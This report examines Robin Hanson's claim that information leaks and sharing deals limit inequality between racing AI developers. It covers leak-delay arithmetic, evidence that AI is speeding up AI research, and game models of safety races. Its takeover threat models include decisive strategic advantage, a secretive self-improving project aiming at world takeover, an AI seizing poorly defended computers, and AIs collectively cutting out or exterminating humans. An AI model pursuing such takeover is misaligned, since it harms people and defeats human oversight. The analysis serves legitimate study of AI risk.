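# Whether shared information and information leaks limit inequality between AI developers racing to be first

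## The claim and the terms it uses

Several companies are racing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and people have long worried that one developer will succeed well before the others. That developer might then use its system to build the next one faster, take most of the market, or, in the extreme case, hold power that nobody else could check. Its lead depends partly on how much its rivals can learn about its work. The economist Robin Hanson argued in December 2008 that rivals would learn a good deal, some of it shared by agreement and some of it leaked, and that this would limit the inequality between AI developers.

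Hanson was debating the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in blog posts that now make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to be arguing that a single AI could go from weak and unnoticed to taking over the world within a few weeks, with little outside help. Hanson also thought very fast growth was possible, but he expected it to spread across many projects.

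Hanson makes the claim in two sentences of *Wrapping Up*, a post of 7 December 2008 that became chapter 46 of the book. He says that developers who feared the inequality that would follow if some of them succeeded first "could exchange shares, or share certain kinds of info". He adds that naturally occurring leaks and shared sources (presumably common code), "both encouraged by shared standards, would limit this inequality". He presents the deals as something developers could do if they were worried enough, but he forecasts that leaks and shared sources would limit inequality. He does not quantify the limit or specify which kinds of information he means.

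Both sentences come from a passage about how strangers cooperate on a large scale, which Hanson attributed mostly to property rights and enforceable bargains. Just as the owner of a pit bull should be able to pay if the dog hurts a neighbour, an AI developer should have to show, perhaps through insurance, that it can pay for the harm its creations do. A nervous insurer would demand tests, which would slow development. A swap of shares is another such bargain. But people only insure against dangers they foresee, and Hanson took Yudkowsky to fear that developers, insurers, regulators and judges would all vastly underestimate the danger from AI. If they did, nobody would make these deals, and leaks alone would have to limit inequality between developers.

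Later in the post, Hanson said he thought the disagreement depended mainly on what he called locality. He divided an AI system into its content, meaning its many small modular features, and its architecture, meaning the few important features that are hardest to separate from the rest. If many developers with real customers use much the same architecture, share content, and improve their systems mainly by adding more of it, the whole AI sector might grow very fast, but it is hard to see how one project would get vastly ahead. If instead architecture matters most, and one project finds twenty deep insights in a row that each double its system's effectiveness, that system becomes about a million times as effective. Hanson thought even that was nowhere near enough for the takeover Yudkowsky described, and said that in AI research he had seen mostly rearrangements of a few old architectural ideas.

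So the forecast about leaks is strongest where progress comes from many small ideas that circulate anyway. The outcome is less clear where progress comes from a few big insights. A developer that finds one can keep it secret and extend its lead, but a departing employee can also take one compact idea with them more easily than many small ones.

In a reply printed under the chapter, Yudkowsky said Hanson had defended the easier claim, that AIs will not race ahead of each other. He thought it was harder to argue that AIs as a group will not race ahead of humans and then cut them out. Hanson answered that AIs would need institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that it is far from easy to exterminate humans while preserving those institutions. A small gap between developers does not settle this disagreement about AIs and humans.

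### What spreads competitors apart and what pulls them together

Hanson gave the reasoning behind the claim in "Friendliness Factors" (chapter 4 of Hanson and Yudkowsky), which he posted three weeks earlier, on 16 November 2008. He imagined several firms competing to make the next generation of some product, such as a lawn mower or a cell phone, and asked how much better the best firm would be than the average firm, the second best or the worst. The wider the spread, the more each firm should worry that this round of competition will be its last. The post lists fifteen factors that affect this spread, several of them suggested by readers.

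Differences in resources widen the spread between firms. So does cumulative advantage, where earlier wins help a firm win again. Resources that are easy to seize and defend relative to their value also widen it, because the first firm to get them keeps them. Scores drift further apart when firms work longer before anyone compares their products, and when design is what Hanson called lumpy, meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. He doubted that innovation is usually lumpy. According to AI Impacts, a research project that has summarised his later views, he holds that most innovation consists of many small things, with a bigger one now and then. With more competitors, the best firm beats the second best by less but beats the average by more.

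Leaks reduce inequality between firms, since firms that can find out what the best firm is doing will copy it. A leaked design is of little use to a firm that cannot read it or fit it into its own product, so shared standards make each leak more useful, though they do not reduce inequality by themselves. Interdependence also reduces inequality, because when firms buy parts from one another, the winner's suppliers share in its gains. Antitrust rules may stop a few firms from winning too much, but other laws may increase inequality by preventing competitors from sharing standards, information or parts.

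If three firms score 100, 80 and 60 for product quality, and each follower closes half its gap with the leader by copying, the scores become 100, 90 and 80. The leader's lead over the second firm halves, from 20 points to 10, and so does its lead over the average. In general, if followers close a fraction *c* of the gap, a lead of *g* points shrinks to (1 − *c*)*g*. Copying alone never puts a follower in front. The example also assumes that the leader stops improving while the others copy, which no real leader would do.

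Hanson expected strong information leaks because of how he read history. His *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) had argued that first movers gained less with each great jump in growth, partly because people got better at sharing information. A commenter on that post objected that farming and industrial methods are easy to reverse-engineer, whereas an AI developer can keep its code on its own server.

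Hanson did see a drawback to narrowing the spread. He wrote that anyone who cares mainly about how good the winning product is should want more variance.

Firms that are closer in quality don't always end up closer in winnings, and three more of Hanson's factors affect whether they do. Demand may be very sensitive to quality. If every customer buys the best product whatever the margin, a firm that scores 100 takes the whole market whether its rival scores 90 or 80. Network effects, where people want the product that others already use, can also give one firm most of the market. But if there are enough different niches, all three firms may survive. When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011, the motion was about winnings. According to Hanson's record of it, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson 2011), they argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would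 quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs.

### What Yudkowsky added

Yudkowsky first objected to the word "friendliness". He pointed out that a mind more powerful than every other could still be friendly, because he used the word to describe a mind's values and behaviour and not its rank. Hanson reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky then agreed with every factor on the list so far and proposed more. Hanson included many of these in the book's version.

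One of them is structure variance, or how differently competitors are built. The more their designs differ, the more their results will vary and the less a shared standard can help, since a follower with a different design may be unable to use the leader's improvement. Hanson and Yudkowsky went on to argue about whether AI systems would differ that much. The later scorecard *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* rates Hanson the clear winner of that dispute.

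The addition that mattered most to the debate was recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. Unlike a better lawn mower, a better AI might well help its developer design the next one. In the example above, the firm on 100 would then improve faster than the firm on 80 because it is already on 100, and copying would have to close the gap faster than this advantage widened it.

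Yudkowsky said he focused mostly on recursivity, structure variance and the curve of self-improvement implied in cumulative advantage. He thought these three explained why human brains took over the world and Douglas Engelbart did not. Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, led a team in the 1960s that built computer tools partly to help it build better ones. The team's ideas lasted, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson was not persuaded by Yudkowsky, writing that he was "not sure" he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams of toolmakers.

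The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small initial lead could grow rapidly once one group automates AI research, until the group can interfere with its adversaries' work and turn its lead into economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. If that is right, leaks would limit the lead mainly before the automation starts, unless they become much faster afterwards.

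Yudkowsky also raised what he called rivalness, which is whether one developer's use of a resource keeps others from using it. Many developers can use a good design at once, unless patents prevent it, and leaks help designs spread. Leaks don't spread hardware, though, and an AI that took over all the poorly defended computers on the internet might then defend them against other AIs.

### Deals that make losing matter less

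The other half of Hanson's claim concerns sharing deals, which work differently from leaks. His entry on them covers firms that own big shares in each other, form a cooperative, or have the same values. He wrote that such firms "may mind less if others win", which lets them tolerate more variance but also share more information.

Suppose the first of the three firms, which score 100, 80 and 60, wins a business worth $90 million and the other two end up worth nothing. Without a deal, the winner's owners get $90 million and the other owners get nothing. If the owners swap shares beforehand, so that each group keeps 60 percent of its own firm and holds 20 percent of each of the others, the winner's owners get $54 million and each losing group gets $18 million. The swap cuts the difference between winning and losing from $90 million to $36 million, but the scores are still 100, 80 and 60 because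 no firm has gained any technical knowledge.

Cross-shareholding, in which rivals own part of each other, could either narrow or widen the gap between their scores. A firm with a stake in its rival has less reason to hide its methods, but also less reason to work hard to keep up. Cross-shareholding should therefore not count as a way of closing a gap unless the firms also start to share what they know. It more directly affects what later models of races call enmity, which is how much worse a team thinks a rival's win would be than its own. Similarly, Yudkowsky wrote that competitors will share more if they have the same values and are thinking of smooth payoffs instead of a race to the Holy Grail. He thought this was why Engelbart could be expected to let other scientists have the mouse, while AI projects with different values would be slower to help each other.

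### Gaps, leaks and decisive leads

"Inequality" is too loose a term here, so this report distinguishes the capability gap from the lag. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the leader and a follower at one moment. The lag is the time the follower needs to reach a level the leader has already reached. One can change without the other. If the leader gains 2 points a month, a follower ten months behind is 20 points short. If the leader speeds up to 20 points a month, the same ten-month lag amounts to a gap of 200 points.

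An information leak is knowledge that reaches a rival without the developer's consent, for instance through staff changing jobs, reverse engineering, or theft. The leak delay is the time between the leader making a discovery and the follower using it.

Hanson wrote of information about "others' efforts", which combines two kinds of information with different effects. Know-how is information about how to build a system, such as a training method. It helps a follower catch up, and the copying example works only with this kind. Progress information is about how far each rival has got. It doesn't help anyone build a system, but it can change how teams act. A team that learns it is close behind may hurry, and one that learns it is hopelessly behind may give up.

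In a winner-take-all outcome, a single project gets so far ahead that the others can no longer compete with or constrain it. "Decisive strategic advantage" is a stronger term, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the position of a project with advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (as quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*). In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale found this too broad to test and proposed a narrower standard, under which the holder must be able to keep developing its technology while stopping everyone else from developing anything stronger, and must plausibly have the political will to do so. One criticism of the idea that Pimpale lists is that the leader's advantage may spread to others as secrets leak, which is Hanson's argument in a military setting.

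The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time. The public frontier excludes unreleased models, so a gap measured between released products may be smaller or larger than the real one. An open-weight model is one that anyone may download and run because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers a system acquires in training. Publishing them is deliberate, so it is not a leak, but it still gives rivals a working system. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. Distilling another developer's model is a leak only if that developer hasn't given permission.

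## How the speed of leaks sets the size of a lead

How tightly leaks limit inequality between AI developers depends mostly on two quantities. Suppose a follower discovers nothing itself and lives on what leaks from the leader, and suppose everything the leader discovers leaks after the same delay. The follower is then where the leader was one delay ago, and the capability gap is whatever the leader has gained since:

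capability gap ≈ leader's rate of progress × leak delay

Epoch AI publishes an index that combines scores from many AI tests into one scale, and the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a leak delay of three months (an illustrative figure, not a measured lag) would give a lead of 3.5 points. That is close to the 3.1-point difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1 in November. It is also about as wide as the uncertainty in a single score, since Epoch AI's 90 percent range for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.3 to 155.1.

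Now suppose research goes four times faster, at 56 points a year, while the delay stays at three months. The gap grows from 3.5 points to 14, because three months now contain what used to be a year's progress. That is about the distance between OpenAI's o3-pro of June 2025 and its GPT-5.5 Pro of April 2026. To keep the gap at 3.5 points, leaks would have to speed up as much as research did, cutting the delay to about three weeks.

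The gap takes one leak delay to reach its new size. For the first three months after the speed-up, the follower is still receiving discoveries from the slow period, so it improves at 14 points a year while the leader improves at 56, and the gap widens by 3.5 points a month. Then discoveries from the faster period begin to arrive, the follower also improves at 56 points a year, and the gap stops growing. A single speed-up therefore enlarges the lead once, and the lead keeps growing only if progress keeps accelerating. If the rate of progress doubled every three months, the gap would also double every three months.

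The frontier has already sped up once. Epoch AI found that models without step-by-step reasoning improved by 6 points a year, while reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, improved by 14. With a three-month delay, that change alone would have widened the gap from 1.5 points to 3.5.

Two of the assumptions favor followers. One is that everything leaks eventually. If the leader gains 14 points a year, and a fifth of that progress never leaks and the follower can't rediscover it, the gap grows by 2.8 points every year, however fast the rest leaks. In practice followers do their own research, which may close the gap or even put them ahead.

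The other assumption is that the delay either speeds up as a whole or doesn't, but it has at least two parts, the time before the information gets out and the time the follower needs to put it to use. AI could shorten the second part, because a follower's AI agents can read a leaked method and test it quickly. Its effect on the first part is less obvious, because that part may depend on when an employee changes jobs. Suppose the information takes two of the three months to get out and the follower takes one month to use it, and AI makes both research and the follower's step four times faster. The delay falls only to two and a quarter months, and the gap is 10.5 points. That is better for the follower than 14, but still three times the original gap.

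### Arguments that the lead will grow

Bostrom makes a similar comparison in *Superintelligence*, using time instead of index points. He compares the length of the takeoff, meaning the climb from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable, with the usual lag between rival projects. In earlier races for strategically important technologies, such as the atomic bomb and the satellite, he found lags of a few months to a few years. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will be in it at once. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting months could produce either outcome.

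Bostrom allowed that followers who copy the leader's ideas make a large lead hard to keep, but he warned against assuming that this effect always gets stronger as the lead grows. A developer that falls too far behind may no longer be able to absorb what the leader is doing, for example because the leader has moved to a platform that the follower doesn't have. Bostrom compared this to a racing cyclist who drops too far back and loses the shelter of the riders ahead. The leader may also get better at keeping secrets. An AI's parts need not have interests of their own, he pointed out, so a project run by AI would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to poach or bribe.

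This is a more serious problem for Hanson than a fixed delay, because a wider gap makes leaks harder to use, which lengthens the delay and widens the gap further. Whether this happens depends on how similar the developers' systems are, and Hanson expected them to be fairly similar.

Yudkowsky had already treated leaks as decisive in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), his most careful statement of his side of the debate. In Section 3.9 he asks why, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the country that knows most doesn't pull further and further ahead of the rest. He answers that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing faster than Australia at the time because it could cheaply import what others had already worked out. Early humans, however, did pull further and further ahead of chimpanzees, because genetic improvements in the human line never reached the chimpanzee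 gene pool. If they had, even a strong feedback between better brains and further improvement would not have left the other primates so far behind.

So Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about what leaks do but disagreed about whether AI projects would be more like countries or more like species. The example also shows that fast self-improvement produces a single winner only if the improvements stay inside one project for long enough.

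People often call a fast takeoff "hard" and a more gradual one "soft". Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, linked a hard takeoff to a decisive strategic advantage gained in a very short time, which makes it much more important to get the AI's values right on the first try. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a soft takeoff can also produce such an advantage. He was answering a view he had heard several times, close to Hanson's, that growth will be continuous, that many projects will share it through trade and technology theft, and that coalitions will form against any frontrunner.

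Kokotajlo's argument is roughly as follows. In the industrial era, a country with a technological lead of about thirty years over everybody else could have dominated them. If AI makes technology advance 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years of progress would take between 3 years and 0.3 years, and a lead of that length is not unusual. The leader could lengthen its lead by hoarding, which means using its best innovations itself instead of selling them.

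His comparison is less clear-cut than the arithmetic. In one of his cases, the Germany of 1939 is sent back to fight the world of 1910. It would have arrived without the foreign trade and supply lines its industry needed, which would have made its thirty-year lead in designs worth less.

The larger difficulty is that the argument assumes progress will go 10 to 100 times faster while lags stay as long as they are today. With a tenfold speed-up, a three-year lag gives the leader thirty years' worth of technology. But if leaks also become ten times faster, the lag falls to about four months, and the lead is again roughly three years' worth. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that within a few months he had found one of his key arguments to be "importantly flawed", and he recommended against including the post in a collection of the year's best. He also offers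 an improved version of the argument before explaining what is wrong with it. To show that a soft takeoff leads to a decisive advantage, one would need a reason to think leaks will stay slow while everything else speeds up, such as Bostrom's point about employees.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answers that no project gets that far ahead on its own discoveries. In November 2008, shortly before "Friendliness Factors", he asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists looking at a business plan from a company called UberTool, and he doubted that anyone should fund it. The company has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the main improvements secret and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, repeating this until it can emerge and more or less take over the world.

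Hanson's real-life case was Engelbart. Few people have tried harder to do what UberTool planned, and Engelbart's team was far ahead. In 1968 it publicly demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and shared on-screen editing, years before most people had seen any of them. Yet it did not take over even the computer industry. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights, as well as a few key ones, before it works well. The small insights usually build up across a large community of people who make and use such tools, so a team that isolates itself to protect its lead misses most of them.

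Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough. A mouse and a good text editor speed up only a small part of the work of inventing the next tool, and they don't change the inventors' brains. On this view, Engelbart's project failed to take off because of this weak feedback, and its failure is little evidence about a project whose tools do the inventing. This is a fair objection to the example, but it doesn't refute Hanson's broader point about small insights. An AI that does research still has to find thousands of small improvements, and a closed project has to find all of them itself.

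In a 2018 post, *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, Hanson wrote that the main reason he could see for expecting one project to get far ahead is that AI progress might be lumpier than progress in other fields. He proposed testing this with citations, because big advances collect far more of them than small ones, and the spread of citations between papers is remarkably similar across research fields. If the spread were clearly more unequal for recent machine learning papers, he would take that as evidence against his view. He also mentioned seeing two big lumps in a row as something that could change his mind.

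Citations are an imperfect measure because a developer that makes a big discovery may not publish it. Reasoning models provide a more direct test. They are probably the closest recent example of a large innovation, because a change in method more than doubled the rate at which the frontier advanced. OpenAI released the first of them on 12 September 2024. By 24 February 2025, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all released their own, according to Epoch AI's list of reasoning models. Hanson doubted that innovations this large would happen often, but three rivals had something similar within five and a half months, as he predicted. Release dates don't show how much of this came from leaks and how much from parallel work that had started earlier.

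### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI is already making research faster, the first term of the calculation is growing, and leaks have to speed up to keep pace. Until 2026 there was little evidence on whether AI speeds up research, and most of the evidence comes from one company.

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures, including the share of AI research and development that AI itself performs. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, describes the method and results in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, messages and documents and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Its model Claude examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated the task was, on a scale from no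 AI involvement to full autonomy. By this rating, Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. AI was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent of the work, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

A system made by the company rated the company's own work, so the exact percentage may be unreliable. The rise from February to August is more reliable if the ratings were consistent. But the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the whole goes. Automating a quarter of the work may save very little time if the remaining tasks are slow and everything else waits for them.

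Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that each engineer was producing about eight times as much code as before, and warned that this overstates the real gain. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times the code is not eight times the research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, concluded from the figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. His estimate relies on standard economic assumptions and on the new code being as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

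Higher figures have met more doubt. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold gain to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy with its AI tools or with no AI help and technical employees who each did four hours' work every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The post's author thought a gain this large very unlikely, and would expect powerful AI much sooner if it turned out to be real.

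The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about fifteen employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central measurement as growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch AI index (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

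Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

The table gives the gap after each speed-up, assuming an old rate of 14 points a year and a leak delay of three months.

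| Speed-up in the leader's research | Gap with a three-month delay | Delay that would keep the gap at 3.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 points | 13 weeks |
| 1.1 times | 3.9 points | 12 weeks |
| 1.4 times | 4.9 points | 9 weeks |
| 1.9 times | 6.7 points | 7 weeks |
| 2.9 times | 10.2 points | 4½ weeks |

The low end hardly matters. The high end would need leaks to travel almost three times as fast.

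Research can speed up for reasons other than AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The gap keeps growing only if research keeps accelerating, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that messier work may be speeding up less.

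Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The public got an estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving, which is progress information, but not what the company regarded as know-how. At least one leading developer therefore takes leaks seriously enough to give up some credibility to prevent them.

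Some observers drew stronger conclusions than METR did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), argued that the public models alone could suggest one jump and otherwise unchanged progress, and that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. He quoted METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

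If Anthropic has sped up and a rival hasn't, the rival depends more on leaks than it used to. But Anthropic sells access to its released models, and a rival whose contract allows it can use them in its own research, so part of the speed-up spreads through trade. Unreleased models don't spread this way, and a company that kept its best models for internal use would be doing just what UberTool planned to do.

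The real speed-up is therefore fairly uncertain. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warned in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI is really automating. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast automated AI research, and that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an extreme intelligence explosion in advance. The available evidence depends mainly on what the companies choose to release.

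### How long a lead has to last

A lead of 14 index points may not be decisive, even though it is larger than 3.5. Nobody knows how many points would give a developer control over its rivals, or whether a point means the same thing at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The leader also needs time to turn better AI into money, machines or weapons, and the followers are catching up during that time.

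In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated for the research group Forethought how much progress might fit into that time if AI fully automated the software side of AI research. They gave about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress at recent rates would fit into a single year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. With a three-month leak delay, three years' progress in one year gives a gap of 10.5 points, and ten years' progress gives 35. The estimates depend heavily on judgement, since nobody has observed fully automated research.

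Davidson also asked, in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), whether economic growth alone could make a lead decisive. The mechanism is like the one for leaks. If two economies are on the same path, one a year behind the other, and both double every twenty years, the follower is only about 3 percent smaller than the leader. If they double every year, it is half the size, and if they double every three months, it is one sixteenth of the size. So a lead that means little in an ordinary economy could be overwhelming in one that grows very fast, even if the leader attacks nobody. But factories and power stations take time to build, and a follower that sees this coming can buy, copy or steal technology, or threaten war before it becomes too weak to do so.

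The last of these could matter a great deal between countries. Rodriguez interviewed two researchers on AI and nuclear deterrence, who thought that even a large AI lead may not give a country dominance over a nuclear-armed rival. An attacker would need to be almost certain of destroying the other side's weapons, because even a first strike that was 95 percent effective would leave it facing nuclear retaliation. It can't test a first strike or a cyberattack on the real target beforehand, and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. The researchers thought the most plausible approach might be a cyberattack on the networks between leaders and their weapons. However fast research moves, a three-month lead might not be decisive against such a rival if the attacker is still unsure of success. A commercial rival has no such deterrent, and might lose most of its customers to a competitor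 with a much smaller lead.

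## Game models of races: effects of a narrower gap on safety

A small lead makes it less likely that one developer will dominate the rest. It may also make the race more dangerous, because a developer with a rival close behind has more reason to skip slow safety tests. Researchers have used game theory to study this trade-off, working out what competitors would do if each chose the best response to the others. They call a set of choices an equilibrium if no competitor would gain by changing only its own choice. The results follow from the models' assumptions, so they are not evidence of how real companies behave, but they help to show when leaks would reduce danger and when they would increase it.

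### The lead divided by enmity

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

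A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can, but every precaution makes it easier to overtake. If the leader chooses safety *s* and wins, it succeeds with probability *s*, so its win is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the follower. The follower can instead overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which makes up for its lower capability. It then succeeds with a probability of about *s* − *D*.

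Overtaking doesn't pay as long as *s* − *D* is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader goes up to that limit, or to full safety if the limit is above 1:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, writing Δ for the lead. If the lead is 0.3, the follower would have to choose a safety level 0.3 below the leader's just to tie.

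| Case | Lead *D* | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| A leak halves the lead | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 85% |
| Shared interests halve enmity | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% |

The two mechanisms in Hanson's claim can therefore have opposite effects on risk. Leaks reduce *D*, which makes the leader less careful, while cross-shareholding reduces *e*, which lets the leader be more careful. If *D* and *e* both fall by half, the risk doesn't change.

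Leaks reduce inequality here, as Hanson expected, but they leave both sides worse off. While *D* is smaller than *e*, the leader's expected payoff is *D*/*e* and the follower's is (1 − *e*) times that, so the difference is exactly *D*. At an enmity of 0.5, the leak in the table lowers the leader's expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.3 and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.15. The follower still loses, and the leader takes more risks. In this model, a follower would publicly refuse the leaked know-how if it could.

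How know-how gets out may also matter. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, so a gift might lower both enmity (*e*) and the lead (*D*), whereas a theft lowers the lead and probably raises enmity. In a race with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 40 percent. It stays at 40 percent if a gift halves both, but rises to 75 percent if a theft halves the lead and raises enmity to 0.6.

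### When teams know how close they are

Information about progress has a separate effect in the model. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's capability. They draw capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

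With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, the model gives a disaster risk of zero when teams don't know even their own capability, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when all capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if that capability is low, and it can then win only if every other team is weak too, which is fairly rare. When all capabilities are public, two excellent teams will also cut their precautions if they are close. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, however, the risk is higher with private information (56 percent) than with full public information (42 percent).

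Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, question the assumption that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so in their model a lead only improves a team's odds, by an amount that depends on a parameter they call decisiveness, *m*. A team whose final score is 0.1 higher wins about 60 percent of the time at *m* = 4 and about 88 percent at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model's result converges to the *D*/*e* formula.

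This greatly reduces the effect of a leak. With capabilities public, an enmity of 1 and *m* = 4, solving their equations gives a disaster risk of 46 percent when the lead is 0.3 and 49 percent when a leak halves it to 0.15. In the original model, the same leak raised the risk from 70 to 85 percent. Two equally capable teams are certain to cause a disaster in the original model, but they do so half the time at *m* = 4 and never at *m* = 2. Close races are still the most dangerous, but when luck matters a lot, cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning so little that teams mostly don't do it.

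Decisiveness also affects whether public information makes a race more dangerous. Public information can calm a race if teams learn that they are far apart, or intensify it if they learn that they are close. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public information is more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6. At that level, a team with a score advantage of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

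They also give historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own in a hurry. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik publicly proved that the race was close and pushed the United States to speed up its delayed satellite project. These cases fit the model, but they show only that countries hurried, and the number of missiles a country has built is a poor measure of how carefully it built them.

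### More firms in the race

Leaks may also keep firms in a race they would otherwise have had to leave. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with public information, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67 to 83 percent. This is because the best team is usually less far ahead of the second best when there are more competitors, as Hanson pointed out in 2008. But if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to come first.

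*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work. Spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of those resources on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

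When there are more than a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can make a catastrophe less likely when there are few firms, because some of the resources go into safety, but they make it more likely when there are many. The model doesn't include leaks, so applying it to them is an extrapolation, but leaked know-how that saves a firm months of work might have the same effect as extra resources. If so, a leak between two firms could be fairly harmless, while the same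 leak in a crowded industry could be dangerous.

*Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) presents a model in which the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but each additional one makes them less reckless. All the players end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the most reckless of them. So it isn't safe to assume that more competition always means more risk.

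### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

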